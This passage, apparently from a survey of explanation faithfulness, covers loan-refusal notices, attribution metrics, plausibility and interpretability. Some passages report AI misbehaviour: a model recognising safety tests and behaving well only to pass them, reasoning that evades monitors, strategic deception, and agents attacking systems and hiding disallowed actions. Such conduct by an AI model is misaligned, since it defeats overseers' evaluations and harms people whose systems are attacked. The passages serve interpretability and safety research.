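Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference near the pass mark suits this setting, because a notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and applicants need to know where they fell short. One of the official examples also uses the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile of every feature.

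In their other example, a short history and high credit use together raise the risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley values for short history and high credit use are 2 each, so a notice limited to two reasons would name late payments and recent applications. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If that figure were wrong, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

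Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can be computed for this example too, and they also point to different notices.

| Reasons on the notice | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Which rule selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, recent applications | 5.5 | 4.0 | Shapley values and sufficiency |
| High credit use, late payments | 7.0 | 6.5 | Comprehensiveness |
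| Short history, high credit use | 4.0 | 5.5 | Largest effect when corrected alone |

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting doesn't determine this choice. Shapley values avoid counting a joint effect twice, which matters if the notice is meant to allocate responsibility, but they are less suitable if it is meant to help applicants. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't a safe replacement, though. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so both factors score zero.

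The case study covers only part of the specification, because Shanklin and colleagues leave the assessment and combination for future work. It is also an argument about one procedure, with no experiments on real notices. Still, it rules out some references on grounds a regulator could check, which a benchmark of metrics wouldn't do.

### Unfinished definition or bad metric?

Wang and Wang hold a harsher view, that many popular metrics don't measure explanations properly. In one of their experiments with the VGG-16 network, masking pixels in random order lowered the score faster than masking them in GradCAM's order, so random numbers counted as the better explanation. Even if the metric correctly measured which pixels disrupt the network when masked, a user who wants to know why the network recognised a dog can't learn that from an attribution that ignores the network.

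Each view is right about some disagreements. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test different claims, so there is no reason to expect them to produce the same ranking. The same is true of circuit scores that compare probabilities and those that compare final answers. The Pointing Game doesn't measure faithfulness under any claim about the model, because an exact attribution can fail it. When AOPC ranks different methods first with an average-colour fill and a random fill, the cause may be measurement error, because most users of a heat map don't care about the fill. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether such reference choices are part of the definition or part of the measurement.

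The view that faithfulness is incomplete without a stated purpose also creates a risk that a company could try several metrics, find one that gives its explanations high scores, and then invent a purpose to fit. Evaluators therefore need to choose the purpose and metric before they see the scores.

### How to choose and report a metric

1. **Write down the claim.** It should be a sentence about the model that could turn out to be false, and that the user of the explanation needs to be true.
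2. **Choose the comparisons, assessment and combination to test that claim.** Give a reason for each from the setting, and mark the ones that have no good reason.
3. **Try the metric where the answer is known.** An exact attribution for a linear model should do well, and random scores or an edge detector should do badly. If they don't, use a different metric.
4. **Check its reliability.** Repeat the test with small changes and with another reasonable fill, and report how much the results vary between inputs as well as the average.
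5. **Compare it with a second metric.** If both test the same claim and disagree, look for a measurement problem. If they test different claims, report both results without averaging them.
6. **Report the settings of the explanation method too.** Sarpong and Commey list five that can change an attribution: how it defines absence, the reference, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing credit back through a network.

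For the loan notices, a lender might report the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Correcting the factors on this notice would lower the applicant's risk score more than correcting any other two |
| Comparison | Replace both factors with the averages of applicants who barely passed |
| Assessment | Drop in the risk score |
| Combination | Average over refused applicants, with the spread |
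| Reason | Applicants should be able to see where they fell short and find errors |
| Unresolved | The rules don't say how to rank factors that act together |

A lender that uses Shapley values would need a first row about shares of responsibility instead, and a reason to tell applicants those shares.

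## Must an explanation be faithful to be useful?

Researchers disagree about whether every explanation must be faithful or only those that serve certain purposes. A lender that must give the actual reasons for refusing a loan needs a faithful explanation, but a chess player who studies a computer's explanation of a move may need only an idea that wins games.

### When the model is its own explanation

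The strictest position concerns explanations used as evidence about a decision. A heat map or list of reasons computed after the decision may be false, and the person relying on it usually can't tell. Rudin therefore argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions need models that are interpretable by design, such as a short set of rules. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) summarises her advice as abandoning after-the-fact explanations entirely.

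The toy pneumonia classifier shows why this is appealing. Its formula is the whole computation, so a hospital could see that the stamp has a weight of 0.85 before the classifier scored any patients.

One objection is that such designs need too much computation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team saw no sign that they would become efficient enough for the most capable models. Eight months later, Steerling-8B weakened this objection by coming close to the performance of similar open models with less computation, though it is still a small model.

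A design that looks interpretable can also mislead, as can happen with text models that predict from a highlighted passage. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) warns that even models with built-in explanations need tests of faithfulness.

### What people read into an explanation

In those models, the predictor receives only the highlighted words, so the highlight is faithful in the usual sense. Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that this isn't enough. People explain someone's behaviour by giving a cause and an intention, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty", and they do the same with models. If a translation program always makes "doctor" masculine, a user may conclude that it "believes" all doctors are men. Someone who sees a highlighted sentence assumes that the model used its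 meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation aligned if the process it describes fits the behaviour that people infer from it.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether highlights could carry information that no reader would expect. They trained a classifier to predict a model's answer from only the positions of the highlighted words. On news articles with four possible topics, where guessing is right 25% of the time, the classifier was right 41.4% of the time for Lei and colleagues' design and 35.4% for FRESH, which trains its parts separately. Some of this accuracy could have an ordinary cause, for example if sports articles tend to name the team in the first line. Jacovi and Goldberg say the result doesn't prove that the predictor uses the positions, only that nothing guarantees it ignores them.

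This matters to anyone who acts on the highlight. A person disputing a legal decision might argue that the model ignored an important sentence. A developer might conclude that the model found the right sentence but misjudged it. Both would be wrong if the answer came from the position of the highlight.

Alignment is easy to confuse with plausibility. An explanation is aligned if what people conclude from it is true of the model, whether or not they find it convincing. The stamp map for the toy classifier is aligned even if a radiologist thinks it is absurd.

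### Why plausibility is a bad target

Of the 181 papers with quantitative tests in Nauta and colleagues' review, 68 measured plausibility, more than measured any other property. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues that choosing explanation methods by plausibility harms users even if the explanations are faithful, because every model makes mistakes and some mistakes come with convincing explanations.

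Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts an answer if its explanation looks convincing and otherwise chooses the opposite answer.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a convincing explanation | 70 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong answers with a convincing explanation | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Convincing explanations in total | 75 | 96 |
| User's correct decisions | 70 + 15 = 85 | 78 + 2 = 80 |

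Method B's explanations are more plausible, but its user does no better than someone who accepts every answer. Method A helps because its explanations tend to look odd when the model is wrong. The paper therefore recommends pursuing plausibility only as an intermediate step, with the aim of making it correlate with something useful, such as whether the answer is right.

The paper also calls it unethical to pursue plausibility to win users' trust, because plausible explanations of wrong answers can manipulate people. The law students who trusted a biased bail model after reading misleading rules are an extreme case, since the researchers set out to deceive them, while the paper criticizes developers with good intentions.

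A defender of plausibility could reply that people must at least understand an explanation. According to the paper, plausible explanations are understandable, but understandable explanations need not be plausible. A radiologist can understand the explanation "this model relies on the stamp" while thinking the model is useless.

### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

A faithful explanation can also be useless. *Position* (2026) reports a survey in which 38.2% of practitioners couldn't fit explanations into their work, and 44.1% struggled to communicate them to decision-makers.

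Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability by actionability, meaning whether its findings lead people to make decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made. By this measure, a precise change to a model, with evidence that it works, scores much higher than a finding that "could inform safety research". They also want comparisons with ordinary methods such as better prompts, because analyzing a model's internals has little practical value if a well-written prompt does the job better.

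People who judge explanations by their usefulness still require them to be faithful. For example, if researchers claim to have found the component that compares items when a model sorts a list, they should be able to swap two chosen items in the output by changing that component.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to the explanations that language models write for their own answers. They consider these explanations highly plausible, "questionably faithful" and potentially very actionable. They also doubt that tests based on altering the input can measure how faithful the explanations are. A model may answer the same question differently on two runs, change its answer when a comma is removed, or answer from memory after the test has removed the decisive words. The last case is a weak objection because, as they acknowledge, if the model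 can answer without those words, an explanation that cites them is probably wrong.

Their position seems inconsistent, because they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". One of their examples suggests a way to reconcile the two claims. A language model lists the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses, and a doctor chooses between them. The list is about the patient, so the doctor can check it against the scans and notes. It has to be true, but it doesn't have to describe how the model works. If the doctor instead uses the list to judge whether to trust the model's own diagnosis, the list becomes evidence about the model and has to be faithful.

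It is unclear whether doctors would keep these two uses apart. Herrewijnen and colleagues ran no experiments, and they cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how well the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activations. In hindsight, the team thinks it learned little from this measure about whether autoencoders were useful. It now measures progress on proxy tasks, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, and tries the simplest methods first. Proxy tasks can also mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only open admissions could do well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception.

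Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly. Developers can check such a monitor on known misbehaviour without understanding everything it detects, but they would still be uncertain how well it detects unknown kinds.

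Some people still hope to understand models fully. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes OpenAI employees who saw a historic advance in Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable. But thezvi doesn't think the work shows that interpretability will soon be solved.

### Which uses tolerate an inaccurate explanation?

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether anyone can check the result without relying on the explanation.

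| Use | What has to be true | Check that doesn't rely on the explanation | Must the explanation be faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating hypotheses | The idea holds up | Test the idea | No |
| Steering a model | The change has the intended effect and no harmful side effects | Measure the behaviour before and after | No |
| Certifying a model | The model avoids some behaviour on every relevant input | Try every input, which is rarely possible | Yes |
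| Assigning blame | This factor caused this action | Rerun the situation, which answers only part of the question | Yes |
| Giving legal reasons | These factors led to this decision | None that the affected person can carry out | Yes |

**Generating hypotheses.** Orgad and colleagues describe 2025 work in which Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and taught them to grandmasters. A concept that improves a grandmaster's play is useful even if AlphaZero computes something slightly different. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) reserves its top tier for this kind of confirmation, in which an explanation suggests an action and a new experiment or trial shows that it works.

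Inaccuracy still matters here, because testing each wrong idea uses up an experiment. Choosing explanations for their plausibility would be especially wasteful, since those explanations would mostly suggest what people already believe.

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a pattern associated with this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind's team cites this as a case where "partial understanding sufficed".

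That is right if the goal was to change the behaviour. But the 8% was also used in a safety audit to measure how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If subtracting the pattern also made the model less cautious in general, some of the 8% came from the steering. Google DeepMind's team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. One could check for them by subtracting unrelated patterns of the same strength and seeing whether misbehaviour rises as much. The sorting therefore has to go by the claim someone makes with a method, because one experiment can be used to support both kinds of claim.

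Lee, Liu and colleagues argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that explanations could evaluate models in a way that test scores can't, because two models can give the same outputs, one for good reasons and the other for bad ones. A claim about a model's internals has to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive to be used this way.

In their example, a program translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and chooses the masculine "El doctor". An auditor wants to know whether the program chose the gender because of the profession. A neuron causes the masculine form, but in the toy training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron may detect doctors, which would be a bias, or men, which would not. Both readings fit all the training data. Sentences about female doctors and male nurses would show which reading is correct.

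Even the right reading of this neuron wouldn't certify the program, because other neurons could produce the same bias. The backup heads in GPT-2 small show that parts of a model can take over from one another. Certifying the program therefore requires an explanation that leaves out nothing relevant. Orgad and colleagues say that verifying that a model has no dangerous mechanisms is a largely unsolved problem, even when its weights are public. A very small model can be certified without an explanation. The toy classifier, for example, has two yes/no inputs, so an inspector can run all four combinations.

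**Assigning blame.** Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and that investigators increasingly need to find the causes. Suppose an agent breaks into a company's server, and an investigator suspects a line in its instructions. The investigator reruns the situation 100 times with the line and 100 times without it. The agent breaks in 30 times with the line and 5 times without it. If the line never prevents a break-in, it causes about 25 of every 30 break-ins that happen when it is present, so the chance that it caused the actual one is about 83%.

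This is strong evidence, and it doesn't depend on any account of the agent's internals. But it doesn't show whether the agent misread the line as permission or recognised that the server was off limits and attacked anyway. Responsibility might lie with whoever wrote the instructions in the first case, and with the company that trained the model in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires a faithful account of what happened inside the model during that run.

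**Giving legal reasons.** Suppose a lender refuses an application and gives "short credit history" as the reason, but the model relied on the applicant's postcode. The applicant checks their record, sees that the history is short, and accepts the refusal. The stated reason is plausible and true of the applicant, and waiting a few years might improve their score a little. But the applicant never learns that the model used their postcode, which might have been grounds for a complaint.

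The applicant can't run the model, so the lender or a regulator has to test the reason before the notice goes out. They could lengthen the credit history in the application, then restore it and change only the postcode. If the risk score barely moves after the first change and drops sharply after the second, the notice gives the wrong reason.
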